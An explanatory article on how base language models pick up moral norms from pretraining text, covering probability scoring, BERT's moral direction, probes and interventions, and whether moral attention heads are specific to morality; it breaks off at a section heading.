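# Moral norms that base language models absorb from their training text

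## Base models and the ways to read a moral norm out of them

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers first train it only to predict words in a pretraining corpus, a very large collection of web pages, books, articles and forum posts. The people who wrote those texts praised, blamed, confessed and gave advice in them, so the corpus contains a lot of evidence about moral norms, the shared standards by which a group calls an act right or wrong. The model learns from some of that evidence. Even with no further training, it distinguishes, at least roughly, acts that people approve of from acts that they condemn.

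Three questions about this separation are empirical and purely descriptive: what it consists of, whose norms it follows, and how much of it survives when developers turn the model into an assistant. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) cautioned in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* that the norms they found come from the unknown group of people who produced the training text, and that a model's scores are no guide to what is right.

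### Learning to predict text

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses the term base model for a language model that has gone through pretraining, the first stage of training, and none of the later ones. A base model works on tokens, chunks of text that are mostly whole words. Given the beginning of a document, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In an example from *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a model given the words "The study found that" might assign 8% of the probability to "participants", 6% to "women" and smaller amounts to thousands of other tokens. The training software compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and changes the model's parameters slightly, so that the model would give that token a higher probability next time. Because the text supplies the right answers, nobody has to label anything,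 and the process can run over trillions of tokens.

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a model trained to fill in words hidden from a sentence, using the words on both sides of each gap. Models of this kind do not write text from left to right, but they produce good numerical summaries of sentences, which made them convenient for early work on moral norms. Today's chat systems are built on models that predict the next word instead.

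Neither exercise is explicitly about morality, but information about moral norms helps a model do both. Suppose a web page opens with a man's account of reading his wife's diary, and a stranger's reply comes next. Over many such pages, a model that gives reproach a higher probability than congratulation will predict better than one that treats the two as equally likely, even if nobody has written that reading other people's diaries is wrong. Marks and colleagues make the more general point that to continue a forum discussion well, a model has to simulate the participants, including their goals and dispositions.

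*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) showed on a toy scale how this can happen without labels. Andreas generated 10,000 short articles for an imaginary encyclopedia, each by a single author. A third of the authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed a different set, and the rest believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas then trained a small network to predict the articles without telling it who wrote them. A simple classifier could still read the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article, with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for one type of author, the network produced that type's propositions 89% of the time. An earlier experiment by Radford and colleagues (2017), which Andreas retells, used real text. They trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found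 one unit that tracked whether the reviewer approved of the product. The unit predicted whether a rating was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and forcing its value up or down changed the tone of the reviews that the network wrote.

A pretraining corpus contains text by people who think divorce is shameful and by people who think it is ordinary. To predict this text well, a model needs to represent both views and have some cue to which one applies. Andreas argues that there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold a belief about any proposition, because beliefs belong to the individual writers it models in context. The same reasoning applies to norms, so "what does the model think of divorce?" is a badly formed question about a base model. The corpus is also an uneven record of norms, since people tend to write about the unusual and leave out what everyone takes for granted.

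### From base model to assistant

A base model treats an instruction as text to continue, and may well continue it with another instruction. Post-training is the later training that turns it into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still trains the model to predict the next word, but on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. Preference training then uses judgments of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict those judgments, and the language model learns to write answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the judgments, without a reward model. Developers may also add reinforcement learning on tasks where correctness matters, such as mathematics and code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this method alongside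 RLHF.

The training stages that turn a base model into an assistant bring in the preferences of particular annotators and companies. A moral judgment from a finished assistant could come from the web or from an annotation guideline, and the output alone does not show which. Base models remove much of that ambiguity, which is the main reason to study them.

A moral distinction in a recent base model need not stem from ordinary human writing. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a current training process in full. It begins with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens and a shorter stage on long documents. The finished base model is the product of all three stages. The midtraining mix deliberately includes instruction data and worked-out reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. Midtraining is under 2%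 of the total, but it comes late and its content is chosen for effect, so it could be the source of a moral distinction. The Olmo team also releases checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from different moments of training, so researchers can test for the distinction before midtraining starts.

### Comparing the probabilities of continuations

The most direct way to read a norm from a base model is log-probability scoring, which gives the model the start of a sentence and compares the probabilities of two endings. For the prompt "Stealing is" with the endings "wrong" and "fine", the score is ln(P(wrong) / P(fine)). A positive score means "wrong" is more likely, and zero means the two endings are equally likely.

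| Prompt | P(wrong) | P(fine) | Score | Score with "It" in place of "Stealing" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing is | 0.040 | 0.005 | 2.08 | 0.00 | 2.08 |
| Stealing is totally | 0.010 | 0.040 | −1.39 | −3.00 | 1.61 |
| Stealing is morally | 0.300 | 0.002 | 5.01 | 3.91 | 1.10 |

In the plain wording, "wrong" is eight times as likely as "fine". Adding "totally" flips the sign of the score, and adding "morally" more than doubles it, because "totally fine" and "morally wrong" are stock phrases. The last two columns correct for this by subtracting the scores of the same endings after "It is", "It is totally" and "It is morally", which leaves the contribution of the word "stealing". All three differences are positive, but the largest is still nearly twice the smallest.

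Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, proposed a correction of this kind, which reweights each answer by how likely it is beforehand in the context of the task. They were addressing a related problem, which is that words with similar meanings have to share a fixed amount of probability. A model that puts most of its weight on "illegal" and "bad" after "Stealing is" has little left for "wrong". Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, deal with this by adding up the probabilities of 14 approving words and subtracting those of 14 disapproving ones. They also had to make evaluative words more likely, because in one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, such words received only 2 to 16% of the probability after a bare phrase and "is". Adding two opening sentences, which call a sunny day at the beach good and a flat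 tyre bad, raised that to between 31 and 63%.

A model's moral verdict can change with the wording of the prompt. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models and reports that changing the perspective from which a scenario was told flipped more than a fifth of the verdicts, while edits meant to push the verdict one way or the other flipped 9 to 12%. This instability does not prove that the models lack a norm, since human moral judgments also shift with the order of the scenarios and the wording of the question, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out. But a score from a single prompt is worth little, so a careful study varies the wording and presents any options in both orders.

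*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared asking a model questions with reading its probabilities directly, testing six models on word prediction, plausibility and grammar. Reading the probabilities generally worked as well as asking or better, and the two methods agreed less the further the question departed from plain prediction. A poor answer to a question about stealing is therefore weak evidence that the norm is missing, especially in a base model, which has had little or no training in answering questions. Reading probabilities also has limits, because a model's internal state contains information that its next-word predictions do not show, a point that *What do your logits know?* (2026) draws from a decade of earlier work.

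### Directions, probes and interventions

A language model represents each token at each layer as a vector, a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A sentence embedding is a single vector that represents the meaning of a whole sentence. With either kind of vector, researchers can find a moral direction by averaging the vectors for a set of approved acts, subtracting the average for a set of condemned acts, and scaling the difference to length one. They score a new phrase by projecting its vector onto that direction, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. In an invented example with two-number vectors, if approved acts average (3, 1) and condemned acts average (−1, 1), the direction is (1, 0), and a phrase at (2, 5) scores 2.

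Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, compute directions by subtracting the average for one set of examples from the average for another. Schramowski and colleagues instead took the line along which BERT's embeddings of selected actions varied most. Both kinds of direction can rank phrases that were not used to make them. But a direction picks up every difference between the two sets, so if the approved examples happen to be more cheerful or more formal than the condemned ones, cheerfulness and formality will affect the "moral" score.

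A linear probe learns its dividing line from labelled examples. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trains one at each layer on pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", and tests it on other pairs. High accuracy means that the hidden states contain some distinction between the two sides in a simple form, but it may be the wrong one. "Betrayed" is a loaded word, and a probe that responds to loaded words will score well even if it is insensitive to what the whole sentence describes. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes the same problem in grammar, where a probe for nouns and verbs may instead identify individual words. To address this, Reblitz-Richardson added a second set of pairs in which the act stays the same and a milder word determines the moral judgement, such as lying to one's parents to protect a younger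 brother or to humiliate him.

A probe's accuracy also needs a baseline for comparison. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the usual ones. One is a probe trained on a network with random parameters, from which it can already extract a surprising amount of information. Another is a probe trained on randomly assigned labels, which it can only memorise; the difference between its accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones is called its selectivity. These controls don't address Belinkov's main objection, which is that the probe and the model are separate systems, so a successful probe shows that information is available but not whether the model uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, urge the same care about what to conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

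To test for use, researchers change the hidden state and watch the output. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction while the model runs:

new hidden state = old hidden state + α × direction

Here α sets the strength and sign of the push. If pushing along a direction makes "wrong" more likely after descriptions of acts, and pushing the other way makes it less likely, the direction causally influences the verdict. In ablation, researchers remove a direction or a component. In activation patching, they run two nearly identical prompts, such as one about comforting a crying child and one about mocking the child, copy one component's output from one run into the other, and measure how much the answer changes.

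An intervention that changes a model's moral judgments may not act on anything specifically moral. If it makes theft sound worse, it might make bad weather sound worse too, so Liga and colleagues compare moral prompts with prompts about manners, prudence and the quality of things. They also note that patching can give convincing evidence for the wrong location in the model.

### Four claims that need different evidence

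Discussions of "moral" language models often conflate four claims. One is that a model *represents* a norm, which means that its hidden states separate the acts the norm allows from those it forbids. Directions and probes can test this claim, and interventions can test whether the representation affects the model's output.

A model *predicts* that people hold a norm when it gives suitable probabilities to statements about them, for example to the endings of "Most people in this town think that gambling is". Like an anthropologist, it can report a rule accurately without sharing it. A model *voices* a norm by default when its text expresses the norm even though the prompt calls for no particular speaker. This is hard to define for a base model, because its continuations take on the views of whoever seems to be writing. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training selects and refines one character,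 the Assistant, which on their account gives a finished system its usual voice. A system *acts* on a norm when its choices respect it, as when a program with access to someone's computer leaves private mail unread even though reading it would speed up the job.

One of the four can easily be present without the others. A base model that continues a villain's monologue well probably represents the norm even though its text expresses the opposite. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work on "moral hypocrisy", a gap between the abstract principles that models endorse and their judgments of concrete cases. Strong agreement with people can be ambiguous. In 2023 Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, a post-trained model, rated 464 moral scenarios much as people did, with a correlation of .95. This result doesn't show whether the model was predicting human ratings or giving the verdicts of its assistant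 character. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) also challenges inferences from such agreement, since agreement on the original wordings need not carry over to scenarios in which a small edit changes the meaning. Even a very high correlation between ratings is not evidence about the private mail example.

### Moral foundations and the harm-based rival

Approval and disapproval make a coarse scale, so most of this research borrows finer distinctions from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account associated with Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham. It sorts moral concern into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Some versions add liberty, and a recent revision splits fairness into equality and proportionality. The theory groups care and fairness into an individualizing cluster, centred on protecting persons, and loyalty, authority and sanctity into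 a binding cluster, centred on holding a group together. Yu and colleagues explain that the theory predicts care will lie closer to fairness than to authority.

The chief rival, Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray's Theory of Dyadic Morality, holds that these varied judgments largely reduce to perceived harm between people. If someone burns the national flag at home, unseen, the foundations account treats the act as an offence against loyalty whether or not anyone suffers. The harm-based account says that people condemn the act to the extent that they perceive a victim, perhaps the nation or its fallen soldiers. This theory becomes hard to refute if every condemned act turns out to have a perceived victim. The foundations account has a different problem, which is that the foundations are not independent. Yu and colleagues read the human evidence as favouring a graded view, because questionnaires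 often recover several dimensions that correlate with one another, and brain imaging shows overlapping but distinguishable patterns of activity.

If the harm-based account is right, a language model should represent cruelty, treason and desecration along a single direction, but if the foundations are real divisions, each foundation should have its own direction. People write about cruelty, flags and churches in different vocabularies, so a model could separate the foundations by topic even if perceived harm determined every moral judgment. Separate directions therefore count against the harm-based account only if a study has ruled out topic as the cause.

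## The moral direction found in BERT's sentence embeddings

Schramowski and colleagues were the first to report a moral direction in a transformer, the kind of neural network behind BERT and today's chat systems. Their preprint appeared in 2021, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2022. They claimed that a single line through the space of BERT's sentence embeddings orders actions from killing people to smiling and congratulating. They also claimed that this order agrees well with human judgments and that nobody had trained the model to produce it. This last claim is the most doubtful, because the embeddings came from a version of BERT that had received additional training. The method builds on research on gender stereotypes in word vectors.

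### Gender and pleasantness in word vectors

A word embedding gives each word in a vocabulary one fixed vector, whatever sentence the word appears in. Training sets these vectors based on which words appear near each other in a large body of text, so words with similar uses end up close together. Differences between vectors also have meaning. For example, subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that in an embedding trained on Google News, subtracting "homemaker" from "computer programmer" also gives roughly that result.

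Bolukbasi and colleagues then looked for a single direction that captures gender. One pair of words is unreliable, since "man" is also an exclamation and a verb, so they took ten pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and computed the difference between the two word vectors in each. They applied principal component analysis (PCA) to these ten differences. PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component explained most of the variation, far more than it does for ten random vectors. They also projected the names of occupations onto the direction from "he" to "she". Nurses and librarians fell towards the "she" end and captains and philosophers towards the "he" end, and the positions correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped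 each occupation is.

They observed that the phrase "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", because writers mention a nurse's sex mainly when it is unexpected. A simple count would therefore associate nursing with men. In the embedding, "nurse" was still nearer to the female words, because a word's position depends on all the contexts in which it occurs, not only on direct pairings. In the same way, an embedding could place "murder" among bad things even if few writers state that murder is wrong.

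Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, turned to pleasantness. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists infer people's associations from how quickly they sort words into categories. In place of reaction time they used cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point the same way and runs from −1 to 1. For a word *w*, a set *A* of pleasant words and a set *B* of unpleasant ones, the association is

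s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

Researchers using GloVe, a set of word vectors computed from web text, reproduced a range of known human associations, from a harmless preference for flowers over insects to prejudices about race and gender. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) later confirmed one of these results, that European-American names score as more pleasant than African-American names. These associations don't concern right and wrong conduct, but the vectors were learned from text alone, without human labels, unlike the sentence embeddings that followed.

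### Scoring actions by question and answer

In *The Moral Choice Machine*, Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues (2019) extended the approach to actions. They first applied the association formula to about 20,000 verbs in the Google News embedding, using general lists of positive and negative words as *A* and *B*. They called the 50 highest-scoring verbs "Dos" and the 50 lowest "Don'ts". The Dos include "love" and "thank", but also "brunch", "picnic" and "sightsee". The Don'ts include "murder" and "torture", but also "rot", "suppurate" and "miscount". They then checked the verbs against AFINN, a lexicon that rates the emotional tone of words from −5 to 5. Among the verbs AFINN covers, the Dos averaged 2.34 and the Don'ts −2.37. This confirms that the lists separate pleasant verbs from unpleasant ones, but it doesn't test whether they separate permitted acts from forbidden ones.

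The second stage worked on whole sentences. Jentzsch and colleagues used the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that produces sentence embeddings, and inserted each verb into ten questions such as "Should I …?", "Is it okay to …?" and "Is it polite to …?". They then measured whether the question lay closer to a "yes" answer or to a "no" answer:

bias(q, a, b) = cos(a, q) − cos(b, q)

Here *q*, *a* and *b* are the vectors of the question, the affirmative answer and the negative answer. A verb's final score is the average over the ten questions. "Smile" scored 0.348 and "harm" −0.730, while "murder", at −0.515, scored slightly higher than "rot", at −0.551. The Dos averaged −0.007 and the Don'ts −0.369, so the boundary between them lay near −0.2, and treating every negative score as disapproval would have misclassified some of the Dos.

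These scores correlated at 0.73 with the pleasantness scores from the first stage. Both sets of scores come from embeddings, so the correlation shows that two systems trained on different text produce similar scores, but not whether either set matches people's judgments. It is also unclear how much of the score reflects moral acceptability, because the method measures how well an answer fits a question, and an answer can fit for other reasons. For the question of what to put in a toaster, the same encoder ranked bread (0.62) above old pizza (0.49) and a pet hamster (0.39). A longer journal version, also called *The Moral Choice Machine*, compared such scores across text from different periods.

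### From chosen verbs to a single direction

The question-and-answer method can only handle actions phrased as a question with two prepared answers. Schramowski and colleagues wanted to score any phrase, so they dropped the answers and looked for a direction, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done for gender. *BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019) gave preliminary results, and the later paper sets out the full procedure:

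1. Choose a set of verbs. The supplement lists 64, although the methods section counts 54. About two dozen are clearly positive ("hug", "thank", "volunteer"), about two dozen are clearly negative ("poison", "slander", "torture"), and the others are mixed or neutral ("eat", "travel", "lie", "divorce"). The positive and negative ones come from the Dos and Don'ts of the 2019 study.
2. Insert each verb into the same ten question templates and compute a sentence embedding for every question.
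3. Average the ten embeddings for each verb, which leaves one vector per verb.
4. Run PCA on these vectors and take the first component, scaled to length one, as the moral direction **m**.

The score of a new phrase with embedding **u** is its projection onto that direction:

score(u, m) = u · m = u₁m₁ + u₂m₂ + … + uₙmₙ

To put the scores on a scale from −1 to 1, they divided each by the largest absolute score, which belonged to "kill people".

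Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the averaged vectors for four verbs were (4, 3) for "thank", (−4, −3) for "murder", (−1.5, 2) for "eat" and (1.5, −2) for "travel". The points spread out most along the line through "thank" and "murder", so PCA returns the direction m = (0.8, 0.6), which accounts for 80% of the total variance. "Thank" scores 4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 5, "murder" scores −5, and "eat" and "travel" both score 0. If the phrase "steal money" has the embedding (−3, −1), its score is −3 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = −3, and dividing by 5 gives −0.6.

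The calculation includes no information that murder is wrong. PCA only finds the direction along which the verbs' embeddings vary most. If the verbs had been "sprint", "gallop", "stroll" and "crawl", the first component would probably have captured speed. A person also has to look at the verbs to decide which end of the direction is good. The direction deserves the name "moral" only if the chosen verbs differ mainly in how much people approve of the actions.

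The gender work was less vulnerable to this problem because subtracting "he" from "she" cancels most of what the two words share. No word differs from "murder" only in being approved of, so Schramowski and colleagues used sets of verbs instead of pairs. Violence or emotional tone could therefore also affect their scores.

The first component explained 25.64% of the variance in BERT's embeddings, but only 12.11% in those of the older Universal Sentence Encoder. The older encoder's second component explained a further 7.86%, so no single direction stood out. The researchers concluded that better language models have clearer moral directions, but two encoders that differ in their training text and much else are weak evidence of a trend. A quarter of the variance is also well short of the "majority" that the researchers claim. A check on BERT's next two components is more persuasive. Their scores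 correlated with human judgments at 0.03 and −0.01, so only the first of the leading components was related to what people approve of.

### Agreement with human judgments

Schramowski and colleagues asked 29 students at the Technical University of Darmstadt 117 yes-or-no questions to find out what people approve of. Of these questions, 23 were about bare verbs, such as "kill" or "love", and 82 added a context, such as "kill time" or "love my parents". The other 12 used "be", "become" and "have", whose acceptability depends almost entirely on what comes next. Context changed the students' answers significantly, so a method that judged only verbs would have failed to match them.

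They then asked the same questions online through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the answers of 234 participants from ten countries. The largest groups lived in Brazil, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, and only nine lived in Africa or Australia. The human score for each question is the balance of yes and no answers, from −1 if everyone said no to 1 if everyone said yes. BERT's scores correlated with the students' answers at 0.78 and with the online answers at 0.79.

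These correlations are high, but a system could score well just by distinguishing acts that nearly everyone approves of from acts that nearly everyone condemns, since many of the questions concern such acts. The paper acknowledges that scores within each group are hard to predict. The test questions also reuse many of the verbs that defined the direction, including "kill", "harm", "steal", "greet" and "help", so the interesting cases are those in which the context should change the verdict. The table gives a selection of these.

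| Action | BERT's score | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Stealing money | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Helping | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Eating humans | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
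| Having savings | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

BERT does best on "killing time", which it scores as mildly positive, close to the human answers, even though the verb alone is among the worst on the list. The score for "helping a thief" also has the correct sign. But helping old people scores well below "helping" on its own, and only 0.3 higher than helping a thief, while the human answers for the two phrases differ by 1.5 points. Eating meat scores almost as badly as eating humans. This could reflect a real disagreement in the training text, since the students were evenly split on meat while the online participants mostly approved. It seems at least as likely that the word "meat" brings the phrase close to slaughter and flesh. The score for guns matches the German students' answers but not those of the online group, which was more divided.

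Scores for longer sentences show a similar dependence on single words. In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues repeated the method in five languages and applied it to film subtitles. Their English model gave "Traitors ... like you!" a positive score, most likely because "like you" usually occurs in friendly sentences. They also found recurring problems with negation, which Schramowski and colleagues had already noticed in BERT.

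A larger test used the ETHICS dataset of Hendrycks and colleagues, which includes pairs of short first-person statements that differ in a few words and in whether the conduct is acceptable. In one pair, the narrator fires a gun at a paper target or at a person. In another, the narrator hides during a game of hide and seek or from a partner who is angry about an affair. Schramowski and colleagues used the moral direction to score both statements in each of 966 pairs. The acceptable statement scored higher in 84.16% of pairs, against 50% for guessing, although they had used none of the dataset's training examples. This is better evidence than the correlations because the statements come from another group's dataset and those in each pair share much of their wording. The moral direction may still be responding to loaded words, since "cheated" and "mad" appear in only one statement of the second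 pair.

The researchers also used the direction to filter the output of GPT-2, an early text generator. They removed candidate next words that would push the sentence's score below zero. On prompts that already leaned towards toxicity, this cut the chance of at least one toxic continuation in ten attempts from 71% to 31%.

### How much depends on the choice of verbs

PCA finds the direction along which the data vary most, so the choice of verbs could have produced the result. Schramowski and colleagues tested this by drawing three random sets of 64 verbs from the 1,000 most common in English and repeating the procedure with each. The scores from two sets correlated moderately with the human answers (0.64 and 0.60), while those from the third had almost no correlation (−0.01). The first component explained about 15% of the variance for each random set, compared with 25.64% for the chosen verbs.

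The two moderate correlations give the theory some support. They suggest that approval, or something close to it, is one of the larger differences between everyday verbs in these embeddings, large enough to emerge even from lists containing "draft", "fish" and "consolidate". But the third set included "kill", "suffer" and "defend", and the direction PCA found there was still unrelated to the human answers. The method needs no moral label for each phrase it scores, but it finds the moral direction reliably only if someone who already knows which acts are good and bad chooses the verbs.

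The exact choice of good and bad verbs matters much less. When the researchers replaced their verbs with an equal number of entirely different Dos and Don'ts, the new first component correlated with the old one at 0.92, so the direction is stable. But both sets of verbs came from the 2019 lists, which Jentzsch and colleagues had compiled by pleasantness. A direction that separated pleasant things from unpleasant ones would be just as stable, and it would also match most of the human answers, since people rarely approve of unpleasant acts. Distinguishing a moral direction from one that tracks pleasantness requires a test that compares moral wrongs with things that are merely bad, such as a spoiled meal.

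### What Sentence-BERT's extra training adds

Reimers and Gurevych (2019) showed in *Sentence-BERT* that averaging BERT's token vectors, the obvious way to get a sentence embedding, works badly. On seven datasets in which people had rated how closely two sentences are related, the similarity of averaged BERT vectors correlated with the ratings at 0.55 on average, compared with 0.61 for averages of GloVe's much simpler word vectors.

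To fix this, they trained BERT further on about a million labeled pairs of sentences from two collections, SNLI and MultiNLI. Each pair is labeled "contradiction", "entailment" or "neutral", depending on how the meanings of the two sentences relate. Two copies of BERT with identical parameters turn the sentences into vectors *u* and *v*, and a small classifier predicts the label from *u*, *v* and the absolute difference |u − v|. The training adjusts BERT's parameters as well as the classifier's. It takes less than 20 minutes and raised the average correlation to 0.77 for the large version of BERT. Schramowski and colleagues computed their moral direction from embeddings of this kind.

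None of the million labels marks an act as right or wrong. But they are human judgments about meaning, and training on them could easily sharpen a contrast between good and bad acts. If one sentence describes a man comforting a child and its partner describes him hitting the child, training on the label "contradiction" tends to move the two sentences' embeddings apart.

Hämmerl and colleagues measured how much difference the extra training makes. When they averaged the token vectors of an ordinary English BERT and applied the same verbs, templates and PCA, the scores correlated with the online participants' answers at −0.13. After they trained the model on the MultiNLI pairs, the correlation was 0.86. XLM-R, a model trained on many languages, went from −0.30 to 0.86 in English. But a multilingual BERT reached 0.65 in English and a Chinese BERT reached 0.70 with averaged token vectors and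 no extra training. They suggest that details of the training or the amount of data may explain these exceptions.

So the correlations of 0.78 and 0.79 come from a BERT model that was also trained on a million labelled sentence pairs, and they cannot be attributed to pretraining alone. The same problem affects the earlier scores from the Universal Sentence Encoder, whose developers had also added supervised training on SNLI. GloVe's word vectors, which are learned from text alone, correlated only weakly with the human answers when Schramowski and colleagues averaged them into sentence embeddings.

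Training on the labelled pairs probably made a moral distinction more prominent in BERT's embeddings rather than creating it. PCA's first direction captures the largest source of variation, which in averaged BERT vectors may be something irrelevant, such as how common a verb is. Approval could still vary along a smaller component, which a linear probe trained on labelled acts might detect. It is also hard to see how brief training on contradiction and entailment could have supplied everything the scores reflect, including the difference between killing time and killing people. Training a network with no pretraining on the same sentence pairs would directly test whether the distinction came largely from pretraining.

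Two smaller experiments by Schramowski and colleagues do not use Sentence-BERT. In one, they had BERT fill the gap in sentences such as "Stealing money is a … behaviour", which uses only what BERT learned in pretraining. The top word for stealing money was "criminal", and for being a good person it was "good". Other answers were poor. Leaving out "common", which appeared throughout, the likeliest words for harming strangers were "dangerous", "normal" and "natural". For helping old people, "dangerous" came first and "good" only third. In the other experiment, they gave GPT-3, a much larger model that predicts the next word, two example questions with answers, "Should I kill?" and "Should I love?". They then asked it the questions from the human study. Its answers matched the human verdicts in 86.48% of cases, against 53.98% for a random baseline.

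## Whether the parts behind moral verdicts are specific to morality

The verbs that defined BERT's moral direction differed in pleasantness as well as in moral approval, so the direction could reflect either. Language models contain enough information about pleasantness to make this a serious possibility. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) used word vectors to estimate the moral polarity of nearly 14,000 English nouns and found that the estimates correlated with people's ratings of how pleasant the nouns are. The paper treats this correlation as a sign that the method works, but we would expect the same correlation if the method measured pleasantness. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reported correlations of 0.83 and 0.76 for pleasantness in two open-weight models.

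The parts behind moral verdicts may represent goodness in general rather than morality alone. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, used the word vectors inside Gemma-3 models to place 301 words on 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise. Three dimensions captured 40 to 55% of the variation, and one of them was roughly good versus bad, as in human ratings. Changes on one scale also affected others. For example, when the researchers pushed the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful", the model became more likely to call winter kind. Pushing a vector along a "moral" direction could likewise affect judgements of other qualities.

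### Three explanations for a "moral" component

Liga and colleagues designed the most precise test so far of what a "moral" part of a model responds to. One of their examples is the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model might continue with "justified" or "wrong". Suppose researchers find a part of the model that changes this answer. The prompt has moral content, it calls for a judgment of someone's conduct, and it contains the word "morally". The part could be responding to any of these, and each possibility predicts a different result when the prompt changes.

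| What the part responds to | Its role in moral judgments compared with judgments by other norms | What happens without the word "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral content | Larger | It stays larger |
| Judgment by any norm | The same | It stays the same |
| The word "morally" | The same | Its role mostly disappears |

The parts behind moral verdicts are mainly attention heads. A model has hundreds of these small units, which bring information from earlier tokens into the hidden state of a later one. In each of 14 models, Liga and colleagues picked the ten heads whose influence on the answer was most clearly larger for 73 moral pairs of phrases than for 32 control pairs on neutral matters such as the weather. They then tested these heads on new pairs. Because they had selected heads that had more influence on moral pairs, the procedure was, if anything, biased towards finding a specifically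 moral role.

The 14 models are seven base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and the instruction-tuned version of each. All of them received plain text to complete, without a chat format.

### Pairs that differ in a single standard

Each new pair has two short phrases that differ in one to three tokens, and one is better than the other by some standard.

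| Standard | Pairs kept | Example, better version first |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 80 | Comforting or mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Prudence | 37 | Inspecting or forgetting the tent before a first camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting or avoiding the host on arriving at a party |
| Taste | 24 | Trimming or hacking the hedges of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | 24 | Verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
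| None (nobody's conduct is at issue) | 40 | The harvest after steady rain or severe drought |

A Claude model drafted the pairs, and five human annotators rated 242 of them without knowing which category any pair belonged to. Liga and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four annotators chose the version intended as better and at least four identified the intended kind of standard, with further limits on the moral ratings. This left 227 pairs. On a scale from 0 to 3, the annotators gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 and the pairs about other norms an average of 0.2. Before running any model on the new pairs, the researchers wrote down their hypotheses and how they would interpret each possible result.

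### Copying and removing a head's output

To illustrate the measurement with invented numbers, suppose that after "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally", the model gives approving words a total probability of 0.70 and disapproving words 0.10. The score is the difference, 0.60. With "Mocking" in place of "Comforting", the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.60, so the score is −0.50. The gap between the two scores, 1.10, is the strength of the model's preference for comforting.

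In activation patching, the researchers copy one head's output from the comforting run into the mocking run. If the score rises from −0.50 to −0.38, the head's effect is 0.12. They repeat this for each head separately. In an imaginary model with four heads whose effects are 0.12, 0.05, −0.02 and 0.01, the absolute values add up to 0.20, so the heads' shares are 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%.

Liga and colleagues compare shares because the raw effects are misleading. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger raw effects on the original moral pairs than on the controls, and the average effect across all heads was 2.25 times as large. But the controls ended in phrases such as "is typically" and had their own lists of answer words. When the researchers instead compared the moral pairs with 81 pairs about other norms, all ending in "is morally" and scored with the same words, the ratio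 fell to 1.03, so most of the apparent specialisation had come from the choice of controls.

Patching shows whether a head can change the answer, but the model might give the same answer without that head. To test this, the researchers ablate all ten heads by replacing their outputs with averages over many prompts. They then compare how much the gap shrinks with how much it shrinks when they ablate random sets of ten heads.

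### The same heads for cruelty and bad manners

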